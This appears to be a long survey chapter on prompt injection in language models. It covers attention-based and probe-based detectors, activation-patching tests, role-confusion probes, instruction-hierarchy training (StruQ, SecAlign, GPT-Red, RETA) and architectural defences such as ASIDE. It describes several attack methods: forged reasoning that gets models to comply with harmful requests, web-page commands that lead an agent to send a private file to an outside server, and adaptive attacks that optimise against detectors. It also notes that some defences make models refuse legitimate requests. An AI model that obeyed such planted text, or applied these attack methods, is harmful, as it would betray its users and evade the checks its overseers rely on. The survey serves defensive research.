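Even a detector with an excellent AUROC can raise mostly false alarms, because real injections are rare in most places. The Common Crawl study found about one per 78,000 web addresses. At that rate, a detector that caught every injection and wrongly flagged 1% of clean pages would raise about 780 false alarms for each real injection.

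### Presence and success

Many injections fail even without a detector, because the model carries on with its task. If a detector blocks every email that contains an injection, Ana loses summaries that the model would have written correctly. Qin and colleagues designed BASIS to predict both whether an injection is present and whether it will succeed.

For each head, BASIS takes the last token's attention weights and computes

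*ρ* = *S*_ins / (*S*_ins + *S*_data),

where *S*_ins is the total weight on the developer's instructions and *S*_data is the total weight on the data. (The actual formula adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) If a head puts 30% of its weight on the instructions, 20% on the data and the rest on formatting, *ρ* is 0.6. One probe uses these ratios to predict whether an injection is present. Qin and colleagues trained a second probe only on attacks, to separate those that the model had followed from those it had ignored.

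They tested six open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on sentiment classification, translation, summarisation and reading comprehension. The first probe detected injections perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000 on every model, and Attention Tracker did equally well. The second probe predicted whether an injection would succeed, with an average AUROC of 0.953. When the researchers used the presence score from the first task to predict success, the AUROC was only 0.707.

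The two probes also relied on largely different heads. In Qwen3-8B, about ten heads were enough to detect an injection, but predicting whether it would succeed took 100 to 300. An injection's presence therefore seems to show clearly in a few heads, while its success depends on a pattern spread across many more. This fits Abdelnabi and colleagues' finding that a probe trained to detect injections does not separate obeyed ones from ignored ones.

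BASIS rejects an input only if both probes give a high score. On sentiment classification with Qwen3-8B and the most basic prompt, 322 of 500 attacks failed without any defence. Attention Tracker rejected all 322, while BASIS rejected about 40. But BASIS also let through 8 of the 178 attacks that succeeded without a defence. With the two strongest prompts, all 500 attacks failed without a defence, and BASIS rejected at most one.

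Across all tasks and models, BASIS rejected 93% of the attacks that would have succeeded and about 18% of those that would have failed. Sentiment classification was the easiest of the four tasks for BASIS. In translation, where the model has to reproduce the content of the hostile text, BASIS rejected about 31% of the attacks that would have failed.

Qin and colleagues also let an attacker see the probes' scores and optimise against them. The best of these adaptive attacks both succeeded and got past BASIS in 12 of 50 cases, compared with 3 of 500 for ordinary attacks on the same task and prompt. All these tests covered single replies. An agent that resists an injection usually keeps it in the context window and processes it again at the next step, when the injection might succeed.

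### Testing for causes

To find out whether an internal signal causes a model to obey, researchers change the signal and see whether the output changes. In *IterInject*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) blocked attention to the injected text in Qwen3.5-27B. Of 28 successful attacks, 9 (32%) failed when they blocked it in the middle-to-late layers, 4 (14%) in earlier layers and 3 (11%) in the last layers. Some attacks therefore depended on attention to the injected text. But most still worked, and with only 28 attacks, the difference between the layers could be due to chance.

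Wen and colleagues changed the activations instead. They gave models the role of a customer service assistant and tried to make them abandon it. When a model was about to comply, they replaced the last token's vector at one layer with the average vector from runs in which the model had resisted, a technique called activation patching. In Qwen3-4B, a probe could detect the attack from the first layer, but patching had little effect before layer 19. Patching at each model's most effective layer reversed 77% to 92% of the successful attacks.

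To check whether the patch just carries over differences between easy and hard prompts, the researchers used prompts that the model sometimes obeyed and sometimes resisted. Patching at layer 24 raised the share of runs in which the model resisted from 57% to 93%, while a random change of the same size lowered it to 15%. The effect therefore depends on the content of the patch and not just on disturbing the model.

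On two public collections with more varied wording, patching reversed only about 12% of attacks, though it was still most effective in the late layers. It also worked less well in agents and in models that reason before answering, where the outcome may depend on many tokens and not just the last one in the prompt.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, tried a similar swap on AgentDojo. They paired each run in which the attack succeeded with a run of the same user task in which it failed. Copying a late-layer vector from the successful attacks into the failed ones raised the success rate to 65%, compared with about 6% for a random vector. The reverse swap reduced the success rate of the successful attacks to 15%. The late layers therefore influence the outcome, but a whole vector contains much more than the source of an instruction, so the swaps don't show which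 information in it matters.

Yu and colleagues then changed only the part of the vector that distinguishes instructions from data. In a simple test where Qwen-2.5-7B chose between two tools, this change never altered the choice at layers 8 to 16, but altered 82% to 98% of choices at layers 18 to 22. Other probes, trained to recognise roles, could already detect the distinction before the layers where changing it had a strong effect, so a probe can find information at a point where editing it does nothing. Even a successful edit shows only that the output is sensitive to that change, not that an unmodified model uses the information in the same way.

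Results so far suggest that models have no single internal signal that controls obedience everywhere and that developers could suppress to stop most injections. Yu and colleagues derived one edit by comparing instructions with data in synthetic tool outputs. It cut the success rate of attacks through tool outputs from 85% to 15%, but barely affected attacks through Slack messages or stored memory. Edits tailored to Slack reduced the success rate there from 35% to 21% in one set of 240 runs. A fixed edit did not help against adaptive attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, which succeeded 26% of the time before the edit and 27% after.

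Detectors that use the same late layers have a similar weakness. Wen and colleagues trained one on layer 24 of Qwen3-4B, and it caught every attack in their test while wrongly flagging 5% of harmless inputs. It caught 48% of the attacks they optimised against it with full access to the model.

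## How models judge who is speaking

An assistant processing the email from Ana's colleague has two kinds of evidence about who wrote the line about penguins. The tool tag around the email marks the line as outside material, but the wording resembles something a user would type. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that when the two conflict, the model usually goes by the wording. They call this *role confusion*, in which the model internally treats text as coming from a role other than the one in its tag and gives the text that role's authority.

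To test this, they needed to measure which role a model assigns to a piece of text, separately from whether the model obeys it.

### Building a role probe

In real conversations, the role tag and the style of the text nearly always agree. User messages are full of questions and requests, and reasoning is full of notes and half-finished plans. A classifier trained to predict each token's role from a model's activations during these conversations could score well just by recognising questions, so its score would not measure the effect of the tags.

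Ye and colleagues avoided this problem by putting identical text in every role. They took 250 passages of ordinary text, each 1,024 tokens long, from large public collections. They made five copies of each passage and wrapped each copy in the tags for a different role: system, user, reasoning, assistant or tool. A classifier therefore cannot use the words to tell the roles apart, and any consistent difference in the activations has to come from the tags.

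The probe could still have used the text's position to tell the tags apart, because some models put their reasoning inside the assistant's message, which pushes the final answer further along. The researchers added random filler of varying length to even out the positions. They also left out the tags' own activations, so the probe had to learn how a tag changes the activations of the text inside it.

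For a token with activation vector *h*, the probe gives each role *r* a score, *w*ᵣ · *h* + *b*ᵣ. Here *w*ᵣ is a learned list of weights, *b*ᵣ is a learned constant, and the dot is the same operation that compares queries with keys in attention. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(*r* | *h*) = exp(*w*ᵣ · *h* + *b*ᵣ) / Σₛ exp(*w*ₛ · *h* + *b*ₛ),

where exp(*x*) means *e*^*x* and the sum covers all the roles. The probability for the user role is the token's "Userness". The paper uses "CoTness" for reasoning (after "chain of thought"), "Toolness" for tool output and "Systemness" for system text. The score for a passage is the average over its tokens.

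The researchers trained a separate probe for each layer and mostly report results from the middle of the model. They accepted a probe only if it worked on new neutral text and also identified the roles in real, correctly tagged conversations that were not in its training data.

### Style against tags

The first test used a short conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning scored 85% on CoTness, while the user's messages scored 3% and the assistant's replies 5%. When the researchers removed all the tags, the reasoning still scored 83%. They then wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, as if a user had typed all of it, and the reasoning scored 85% on CoTness and 2% on Userness.

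The probe had learned only the effect of tags, so something in the style of the reasoning must shift the activations in the same direction as a reasoning tag. The probe must assign untagged text to some role because it has no "none of these" option, but that alone would not make it pick the right role so consistently.

A larger test, using 200 real conversations and four open models, compared users' messages under their correct tags with the same messages under tool tags. If tags alone determined who the models took the speaker to be, Userness would fall to about 0% and Toolness would rise to about 100% under the tool tags.

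| Model | Userness, user tags | Userness, tool tags | Toolness, tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 88% | 9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88% | 85% | 10% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88% | 79% | 18% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 84% | 76% | 20% |

The results from Ye and colleagues support the claim that style usually outweighs the tag when the two conflict, but not their stronger conclusion that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's activations. Their probes can identify which tag surrounds a neutral passage, so the tags do leave a trace, and in the table they raise Toolness by 6 to 15 percentage points. The gap between Userness and Toolness was also smaller in a realistic setting, where the planted commands in 100 attacks on an agent reading web pages averaged 51% Userness and 33% Toolness.

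### From confusion to obedience

The researchers next tested whether attacks succeed more often when the model confuses roles. They used text that imitates the model's own reasoning, with the conclusion that a forbidden request is allowed. A model normally acts on the conclusions of its reasoning, so text that it mistakes for its own reasoning should face little scrutiny.

Researchers tested forged reasoning on six OpenAI models with 313 harmful requests, making one attempt at each. Without the forged reasoning, the models complied with at most 4% of the requests. With it, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time on average, ranging from 17% on one GPT-5 model to over 80% on the weakest models. The quality of the argument made little difference. Absurd reasons, such as the user owning a lucky coin, worked 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones.

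Style mattered far more. When the researchers reworded the forged reasoning to keep its argument but remove its characteristic style, average success fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, the original forged text scored 79% on CoTness, the model's genuine reasoning scored 68%, and the reworded text scored 29%.

Across all 626 attempts, half in the original style and half reworded, the attack succeeded in 9% of those with the lowest CoTness scores and 90% of those with the highest. Part of this trend reflects the difference between the two styles. Mogford, a professional AI security tester who repeated the main experiments on gpt-oss-20b, found the same general pattern but reports that CoTness no longer predicted success when style was held fixed.

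A second experiment avoids much of this problem because the command never changed. An agent running on gpt-oss-20b had to summarise a web page that contained a command to send a private file to an outside server. The researchers varied only the text around the command, testing 212 versions. Some versions attributed the command to the user, some to another role, and some to no one. Across 1,000 attempts, the command succeeded 2% of the time when its Userness was lowest and 70% when it was highest.

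Userness also predicted success among versions that claimed the same source. In the researchers' regression, an increase of ten percentage points in Userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8. But at equal Userness, the odds of success were about 2.3 times as high when the text claimed that the user wrote the command as when it claimed that the assistant did. The false claims therefore seem to have some effect that the probe does not measure.

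### Is role confusion the cause?

Mogford asks whether the probe measures something the model acts on or only something that accompanies what the model acts on. Mogford compares the second case to a thermometer, whose reading can predict who is ill even though cooling the thermometer doesn't cure anyone.

Mogford tested this by changing the activations while leaving the text alone. Pushing them along the probe's reasoning direction barely affected how often the attack worked. Pushing them along a direction built specifically to change compliance also had almost no effect, so the method was too weak to provide evidence for or against role confusion. Replacing all the activations for the forged text with those for the reworded text cut success from 75% to 25%, but so did a random change of the same size. These tests used only 16 harmful requests. Mogford also found that about 95% of the internal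 difference between the original and reworded text lay outside the directions that the role probe measures.

Charles Ye replied that the probe's direction measures the model's role signal but is not the signal itself. The paper's causal argument relies on the 212 versions of the web page. The command was the same in every version, and the researchers measured Userness before the model responded, so obedience could not have caused the high scores. Ye argues that any hidden third factor would have to follow the real tags, respond to false claims about the source and affect obedience, and that such a factor would be role perception or part of it.

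This argument holds if false claims affect obedience only through the perceived role. They might also affect it in other ways, such as by making the command stand out from the rest of the page. The extra effect of the claims in the regression fits that possibility, but it could also mean that the probe measures the role imperfectly.

Yu and colleagues provide more direct evidence that this kind of internal information matters. On AgentDojo, their edits, derived from successful and failed attacks, made attacks succeed less often when applied to the injected text or just before the model acted, but did little at random positions.

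Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted the role probe to two newer open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B. They used 2,000 attacks per model and 1,000 harmless inputs to measure how closely the models' internal representations of outside text resembled those of system text. The probe distinguished successful attacks from harmless inputs with an AUROC of 0.82 on Qwen and 0.80 on Gemma. For failed attacks, the figures were 0.63 and 0.76. Role confusion is therefore associated with attack success on these models too. Attention Tracker, the detector based on attention weights, was better at detecting successful attacks, with AUROCs of 0.95 on Qwen and 0.89 on Gemma.

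The successful and failed attacks in that test also differed in wording and length, which could account for some of the gap. The same concern applies to many probes. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) points out that position, length or formatting can serve as proxies for the injection in standard test data from agents.

### Position and the system prompt

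Position, like style, can outweigh a tag. Developers usually put the system prompt first, so a model could learn to treat whatever comes first as system text. To test this, Ye and colleagues took 200 conversations, removed the tags, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly tagged system prompt 100 tokens from the start. On gpt-oss-20b, the untagged text at the beginning scored close to 100% on Systemness, while the tagged system prompt scored about 5%.

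Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, had already found the same tendency in a model's behavior. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to treat system text as instructions and user text as data, then told it to check passwords. At first it resisted every attempt in a simple test attack. When they put general sentences, such as a reminder to be accurate, before the password instruction, it resisted less than half the time. In another version, they changed only the numbers that mark each token's position. The model treated the password instruction less like an instruction as these numbers placed it further from the start.

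Earlier studies had found that system prompts lose priority as they get longer, and position may explain why. In 160 prompts where system and user instructions conflicted, Ye and colleagues used the ratio of Systemness to Userness to predict which instruction gpt-oss-20b would follow. The AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.59 for a prediction based on length. They measured the position effect inside this model only.

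### What models do when roles conflict

Other researchers have measured role separation from outputs alone, which also works for models whose activations they can't access. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) placed a simple question either in a model's instructions or in the data it was supposed to process. For example, the task might be to classify the sentiment of a business report, and the question might ask what a group of crows is called. If the reply contains the word "murder", the model has almost certainly answered the question.

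The separation score is based only on the questions a model answers when they are in its instructions. It is the share of those questions that the model does not answer when they are in the data. If a model answers 80 questions in its instructions and still answers 60 of them when they are in the data, its score is 20/80, or 25%.

On 9,160 test items, nine models scored between 13% and 73%. GPT-4 scored 21%, while the older GPT-3.5 scored 57%, perhaps because a more capable model can both classify the report and answer the question. The test put instructions in the system prompt and data in the user's message, which is a little unfair to models trained to help users. When the prompt explained which part was which, GPT-4 reached 95%, but the average for the seven open models rose only from 38% to 53%. Fine-tuning raised that average to 96%, but the share of questions those models answered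 when they should have fell from 68% to 50%.

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested six models, including versions of GPT-4o and Claude, on conflicting instructions, such as a system prompt requiring at least ten sentences and a user message requiring fewer than five. The models followed such instructions 75% to 91% of the time when there was no conflict, but when there was one, they followed the system prompt in only 10% to 46% of cases on average. The tests involved no attacker, and the models rarely mentioned the contradiction.

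Newer models differ widely. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicting system and user instructions. When the user's instruction was written like a jailbreak, two Llama models followed the system prompt at most 2% of the time, while Gemma-4-31B, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma-4-E4B showed no such collapse. This was true of gpt-oss-20b even though the role probes showed that style overrides tags in that model. Models may favour the system prompt partly because it normally comes first, which would not protect them from a command in a web page.

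### Misreading a role or ignoring it

These behavioural failures may occur because a model assigns text to the wrong role, or because it assigns the right role but still does not give the more authoritative source priority. Ye and colleagues favour the first explanation, but there is evidence for the second too.

Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, estimated how much each of two conflicting instructions contributed to the first token of Llama 3.1 8B's reply. When the system prompt conflicted with the user's message, the two instructions pushed in opposite directions in 26% of cases, but the system instruction contributed at least as much as the user's in only 7% of cases. When both instructions were in the user's message and one claimed the support of most professionals, they pushed in opposite directions in 16% of cases, and the instruction claiming that support contributed at least as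 much as the other in 71% of cases. Zeng concludes that the model detects the conflict between roles but does not settle it in favour of the system prompt.

*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) reports that a probe can detect when a model has just read an injection, even in base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants. In further results that Gupta and Tembey summarise, the same researchers examined 634 steps at which their probe had correctly flagged an injection to Qwen3-8B. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk in its reasoning but took no defensive action, so better role perception alone would not fix those cases.

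### Perception or memorisation

Many models resist simple injections, but they may do so in different ways. A model that uses the tool tag could reject a planted command however it is worded, while one that has memorised what attacks usually look like may fail when the wording is new. Most tests cannot show which method a model uses, because the attacks appear only in untrusted text during both training and testing.

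Wang and colleagues tested whether a model responds to the source of a suspicious sentence by moving the sentence between the user's message and the system prompt. They gave GPT-3.5 a system prompt that limited the advice it could offer, a user request that broke those limits, and a sentence telling the model to ignore them. The model should still refuse when the sentence is in the user's message, but it should refuse less often when the sentence is in the system prompt, because whoever writes the system prompt is entitled to lift the limits. The original model refused 100% of the time in the first case and 74% in the second. After fine-tuning on data designed to teach an instruction hierarchy, it refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time. The fine-tuned model had become less sensitive to the source of the sentence, even though its refusal rate would have passed for excellent resistance on an ordinary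 test.

Their Llama experiments used only harmless training examples, so the model had no attacks to memorise, but it learned other shortcuts. It treated certain tasks, such as checking grammar, as instructions wherever they appeared, and its output barely changed when the researchers swapped the system and user text. Training on swapped examples raised its resistance to one set of hijacking attempts from 33% to 72%. The researchers then found that the model was relying on how close text was to the start of the input.

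Ye and colleagues also conclude that current resistance comes from memorisation. In their agent tests, ordinary planted commands succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%. Adding forged reasoning to the same commands raised the success rate to 56–70%. The forged reasoning was inside the same tool tag as the commands, so it should not have helped if the models had been relying on the tag.

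A model can also check whether a command fits the user's request, which doesn't require recognising either the tag or the attack. If Ana has asked for a summary, the assistant could notice that forwarding her files is not part of the task. This check would fail when the injected request resembles the task, but it could stop some attacks that no one has seen before.

The evidence from inside models is also limited. Ye and colleagues probed four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and they attacked larger commercial models without observing their activations. A linear probe can find a role only if the model represents it along a fairly consistent direction. The researchers say that every model they tested separated user from assistant text well, but fewer separated out reasoning. They say gpt-oss-20b was unusually good for this purpose, and most of their detailed results come from it.

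### What roles are for

Roles began as a formatting trick. Language models from around 2020 might continue a question with more questions, so people wrote "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it to get an answer. Developers later turned these labels into tags that only the software can add, and introduced the tool and reasoning roles as they needed them.

Ye and colleagues argue that each division between roles lets developers train for goals that would otherwise conflict. A final answer should be clear and short, whereas reasoning needs room for false starts, so rewarding both in the same text would make one of them worse. Developers usually do not train the model to predict the tokens in user messages, so it only has to understand them. The division between user and tool separates instructions from data. On this view, prompt injection is one result of a wider failure to keep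 roles apart. That failure can happen without an attacker, as when Claude writes something that sounds like a user's command and later follows it.

This account also suggests that relying on memorised attacks has a drawback. A model that cannot tell forged reasoning from its own has to treat both as suspect. Ye and colleagues report that the leading commercial models can now mostly resist forged reasoning, but seem to do so by discounting text that does not sound like their own reasoning. If a model sometimes rejects its own conclusions, its written reasoning predicts its actions less reliably, which makes the model harder for people to monitor. Similarly, a model that learns to treat every request to upload a file as suspect will refuse some uploads that its user wants.

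## Training and redesigning models to rank instructions by source

Role tags show a model where text came from, but the model has to learn how to use that information. In April 2024, OpenAI researchers published a method for teaching models an *instruction hierarchy*, a ranking of roles that determines which instruction to follow when two conflict. Other groups have proposed different training methods, and some have changed the transformer architecture so that a token's source affects how the model processes it.

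### Teaching the ranking by example

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) ranked system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool output. They still wanted models to follow some lower-ranked instructions. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should reply in Spanish if a customer asks, because the request fits the developer's instructions. They called such instructions *aligned* and the rest *misaligned*. Even a request that is only off-topic, such as asking the car chatbot to explain a physics equation, can be misaligned.

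To make aligned examples, the researchers had a language model write compound requests, such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish", and split them into pieces. They put the pieces in messages with different roles, so the system message might ask for a poem and the user message for Spanish. The model being trained learned to give the reply it would have given if the whole request had been in the system message.

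The model learned to respond to inputs containing misaligned instructions as if it had never seen those instructions. For example, if a developer asks for the main verbs in a passage that contains an order to say hello, the correct reply lists the verbs, including those in the order. When the model could not sensibly continue, the correct reply was a refusal.

The researchers needed correct replies to thousands of such inputs. For tasks like summarising, they generated these replies by adding a system message that told a model to treat any instructions in the text as data. They discarded replies in which the injection still worked, then trained the model on the rest without the extra message. For injections in web pages, they trained a second language model to write the planted text and rewarded it for confusing the first. This version of the hierarchy treated every instruction in a web page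 or tool result as misaligned.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples, first by imitation and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies that people are likely to prefer. Resistance improved on all the main tests, by up to 63% compared with a model trained without the hierarchy examples. It also improved by up to 34% on attacks they deliberately left out of training, such as jailbreaks and injections through tools other than the browser. Scores on general ability tests were about the same.

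The new model refused more harmless requests in two tests. One used ordinary questions about the system prompt, such as whether the chatbot had a browser, and the other harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues had designed both tests to provoke mistakes and expected little effect in normal use. They also thought powerful attacks would probably still work.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) refines the ranking by using five levels and penalising a violation more heavily when it overrides a higher level.

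### StruQ and SecAlign

Other researchers have developed methods on open models. Most of these methods have only two levels, trusted instructions and untrusted data. *StruQ* (2024), which appeared two months before OpenAI's paper, uses a program called a front end to put the instructions and the data in separate, marked parts of the input. The researchers then train the model on examples in which the data sometimes contains an extra instruction and the correct reply ignores it.

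Training works by reducing a number called the loss. StruQ's loss is

−log *p*(*y*_w | *x*),

where *x* is the input, including the injection, *y*_w is the correct reply, and *p* is the probability that the model gives that reply. The loss falls as the correct reply becomes more likely.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) argue in *SecAlign* that training a model only on the correct reply is not enough. In a classifier with only two possible answers, making the right one more likely makes the wrong one less likely. But a language model can write an enormous number of different replies, so the correct reply can become more likely while the attacker's preferred reply stays almost as likely as before. SecAlign therefore shows the model both replies and trains it to prefer the correct one.

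Nobody has to write or label these examples by hand, because the researchers build them from a public collection of instructions and answers. For example, they might take a request for a Python function that checks whether a number is prime, and add another question from the collection about whether dinosaurs exist. The preferred reply is the function, and the rejected reply is the collection's answer about dinosaurs. In about 90% of the examples, the added instruction directly follows the data. In the rest, it follows a fake reply that makes the original task look finished.

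SecAlign's loss comes from an existing method called direct preference optimisation:

*L* = −log σ( *β* log [π_θ(*y*_w | *x*) / π_ref(*y*_w | *x*)] − *β* log [π_θ(*y*_l | *x*) / π_ref(*y*_l | *x*)] ).

- *x* is the input with the injected instruction.
- *y*_w is the preferred ("winning") reply, which does the user's task, and *y*_l is the rejected ("losing") reply, which follows the injection.
- π_θ is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply.
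- π_ref is the probability from a frozen copy of the model, made before this training began. Dividing by it shows how much the training has changed each reply's probability, and discourages large changes overall.
- *β* sets how much a given change counts. SecAlign uses 0.1.
- σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−*z*) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Suppose the input is the email to Ana, the preferred reply is a summary, and the rejected reply is a joke about penguins. Any particular reply is very unlikely, so it is easier to work with the natural logarithm of its probability. Suppose the frozen copy gives the summary a log probability of −20 and the joke −15, which makes the joke about 150 times as likely. The table shows the losses before training and for two possible results of training.

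| | Summary | Joke | StruQ's loss | SecAlign's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | −20 | −15 | 20 | 0.69 |
| Summary more likely, joke unchanged | −18 | −15 | 18 | 0.60 |
| Summary more likely, joke much less likely | −18 | −45 | 18 | 0.04 |

In the last row, the summary's log probability has risen by 2 and the joke's has fallen by 30. Multiplying these changes by *β* gives 0.2 and −3, which differ by 3.2. Since σ(3.2) is about 0.96, the loss is −log 0.96, or about 0.04. StruQ's loss is the same in the last two rows, even though the joke is still 20 times as likely as the summary in the middle row.

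Chen and colleagues saw a similar difference in Llama-7B. The average log probability of the rejected replies was about −140 after StruQ's training and about −300 after SecAlign's. The preferred replies did not become less likely after SecAlign's training.

The researchers then tested StruQ and SecAlign on 208 tasks, with an injection that told the model to begin its reply with a particular word. SecAlign stopped all the handwritten attacks. They also tried three automated methods that use full access to the model to search for effective wording. The strongest succeeded 89% of the time on an undefended Mistral model and 97% on an undefended Llama 3 8B. StruQ reduced these rates to 27% and 45%, and SecAlign reduced them to 1% and 8%. SecAlign did not lower the models' scores on a general test of helpfulness, although that test used single requests with no earlier conversation.

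### Training against an automated attacker

SecAlign trained its models only on attacks written in advance. An alternative is to train an attacker alongside the defender, so that the attacks get harder as the defender improves. In *GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI describes training a language model this way to attack other models.

GPT-Red trained against a varied group of defender models, and both sides learned at the same time. Each exercise specified what text GPT-Red could control, such as the body of an email or a banner on a web page, and what counted as a successful attack. GPT-Red earned a reward when it made a defender fail, for instance by getting it to follow an injection. The defenders earned a reward for resisting the attack and completing their original task, so they could not succeed by refusing everything.

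The defenders were used only to train GPT-Red. Once GPT-Red was finished, OpenAI used it to write injections for training GPT-5.6, the model it was about to release. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private so that criminals cannot use it.

In scenarios it had not trained on, GPT-Red found a successful attack on the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human testers. It also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, after practising on a simulated copy. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order.

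GPT-5.6 Sol, the version that OpenAI highlights, follows 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, averaged over all attempts. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injection, it fails one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. Forged reasoning, the attack that Ye and colleagues used to study role confusion, worked over 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports no loss of general ability and no increase in refusals of legitimate requests, but its article gives no figures for either.

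The 0.05% figure may understate the model's vulnerability, because the model had trained on injections from the same attacker. Indirect injections succeeded more often in OpenAI's tests, in 3.77% of attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.94% on a companion model, GPT-5.6 Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. *Heads of Security* reports that a different automated attacker, trained specifically against GPT-5.6 Luna, achieved 36% of its goals. The two tests used different tasks, so the rates are not directly comparable, but GPT-5.6 Luna is clearly less secure against some attackers than OpenAI's tests suggest.

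OpenAI brought GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to ChatGPT on 7 October 2026. Its safety report on them, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has a section on prompt injection. Bao (2026), in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the figures from it:

| Test | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy | 99.99% | 99.79% |
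| Indirect injection | 97.13% | 95.80% |

The test in the top row measures how well a model keeps to its system-level instructions when other text contradicts them, as Cross (2026) explains in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, though news reports often describe it as resistance to direct injection. TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's percentages for GPT-5.6 are based on attack attempts in its own test environments and don't measure the chance that someone will break into a real product.

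If the GPT-6 figures also count attempts, indirect injections succeed against GPT-6 Sol 2.87% of the time, and an attacker with ten independent attempts would have about a 25% chance of succeeding at least once. Sol's rate fell from 3.77% in GPT-5.6, but Luna's rose from 2.94% in GPT-5.6 to 4.20% in GPT-6. OpenAI may have changed the tests in between, so the rise does not prove that Luna got worse.

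### Checking actions against the user's task

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticise most defences for looking for signs of an injection in the outside text, which the attacker can reword as often as necessary. Their method, RETA, trains an agent to check whether its next action follows from the user's request, because the attacker can't change that request.

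RETA first trains an attacker model to write injections against a frozen copy of the agent. An attacker rewarded only for success tends to repeat one trick, so RETA also rewards it for using strategies that its earlier attacks did not cover. RETA then trains the agent on the successful attacks. After each tool result, the agent writes out its reasoning about whether its planned action fits the user's task. It earns rewards for ignoring the injected task, completing the user's task and producing this reasoning.

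He and colleagues tested RETA on AgentDojo with six attack methods that revised their injections after seeing how the agent behaved. Each method succeeded less than 10% of the time, with averages of 2.92% and 3.75% on two small open models. The agents still completed most of the tasks they could do before. The researchers used only 40 attack cases per model because adaptive attacks are expensive to run, so these averages probably represent about seven and nine successes in 240 tests.

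The check has much less information to use when the user's request is vague, for example if Ana asks the assistant to deal with everything in her inbox.

### Marking every token with its source

Training can change how a model responds to role tags, but the word "joke" still starts with the same vector in Ana's request as in her colleague's email. The tags are only a few tokens, and *Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) suggests that their influence may fade in a long document, so it adds information about the source to every token instead.

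Their method has one learned vector for each of four sources: system, user, data and the model's own output. Before the first layer, the software adds the source's vector to the token's usual one:

*e* = *e*_token + *e*_source.

The word "joke" then has a different starting vector in each source. In Qwen3-4B, where vectors have 2,560 numbers, this would add only 10,240 numbers to learn. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) extends the idea with a second learned vector for each source, so the effect can vary from token to token.

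Wu and colleagues tested these segment embeddings on Llama 2 13B. They first trained the model only on harmless examples, with special markers around the data, and it resisted 51% of attacks. Adding segment embeddings raised this to 66%. The model's general helpfulness hardly changed. The researchers acknowledge that the method gives limited protection against adaptive attacks.

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, use a rotation instead of an added vector. The software leaves the vectors for instructions alone. It splits each data token's vector into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by 90 degrees, so that

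(*a*, *b*) becomes (−*b*, *a*).

For example, (3, 1, −2, 4) becomes (−1, 3, −4, −2). The new vector has the same length as the old one and is at a right angle to it. Every data token gets the same rotation, so words with similar vectors still have similar vectors afterwards. The model therefore keeps most of what it learned about how words relate. The rotation adds no parameters to train, but the model still needs fine-tuning to work with the rotated vectors.

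The researchers trained six models on about 52,000 ordinary instructions, with no attacks among them. ASIDE raised the separation score from Zverev's earlier work by 12 to 44 percentage points compared with the same models using only markers and a prompt that explained them. On four sets of indirect attacks, the average success rates fell as follows:

| Test set | Markers and prompt | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
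| BIPIA, ordinary text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, standard attacks | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, altered attacks | 45% | 36% |

ASIDE had less effect on direct injection. It lowered attack success rates by about nine percentage points on two tests, by three on another and not at all on a fourth.

To test whether the rotation caused the improvement, Zverev and colleagues took a trained ASIDE model and left the injected words unrotated, as if they were instructions. The model then followed the injections almost twice as often. This is good evidence that the rotation matters, because the text was identical and only the starting vectors changed.

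The ASIDE paper's tests of segment embeddings were less encouraging. On Llama 2 13B, the model that Wu and colleagues had used, segment embeddings reduced the success rate of StruQ's standard attacks only from 45% to 44%. This may be because the separation between instructions and data fades in later layers. With either method, a linear probe could separate the two perfectly before the first layer. ASIDE kept them well separated in later layers, but with segment embeddings the separation fell to about the level of an ordinary model.

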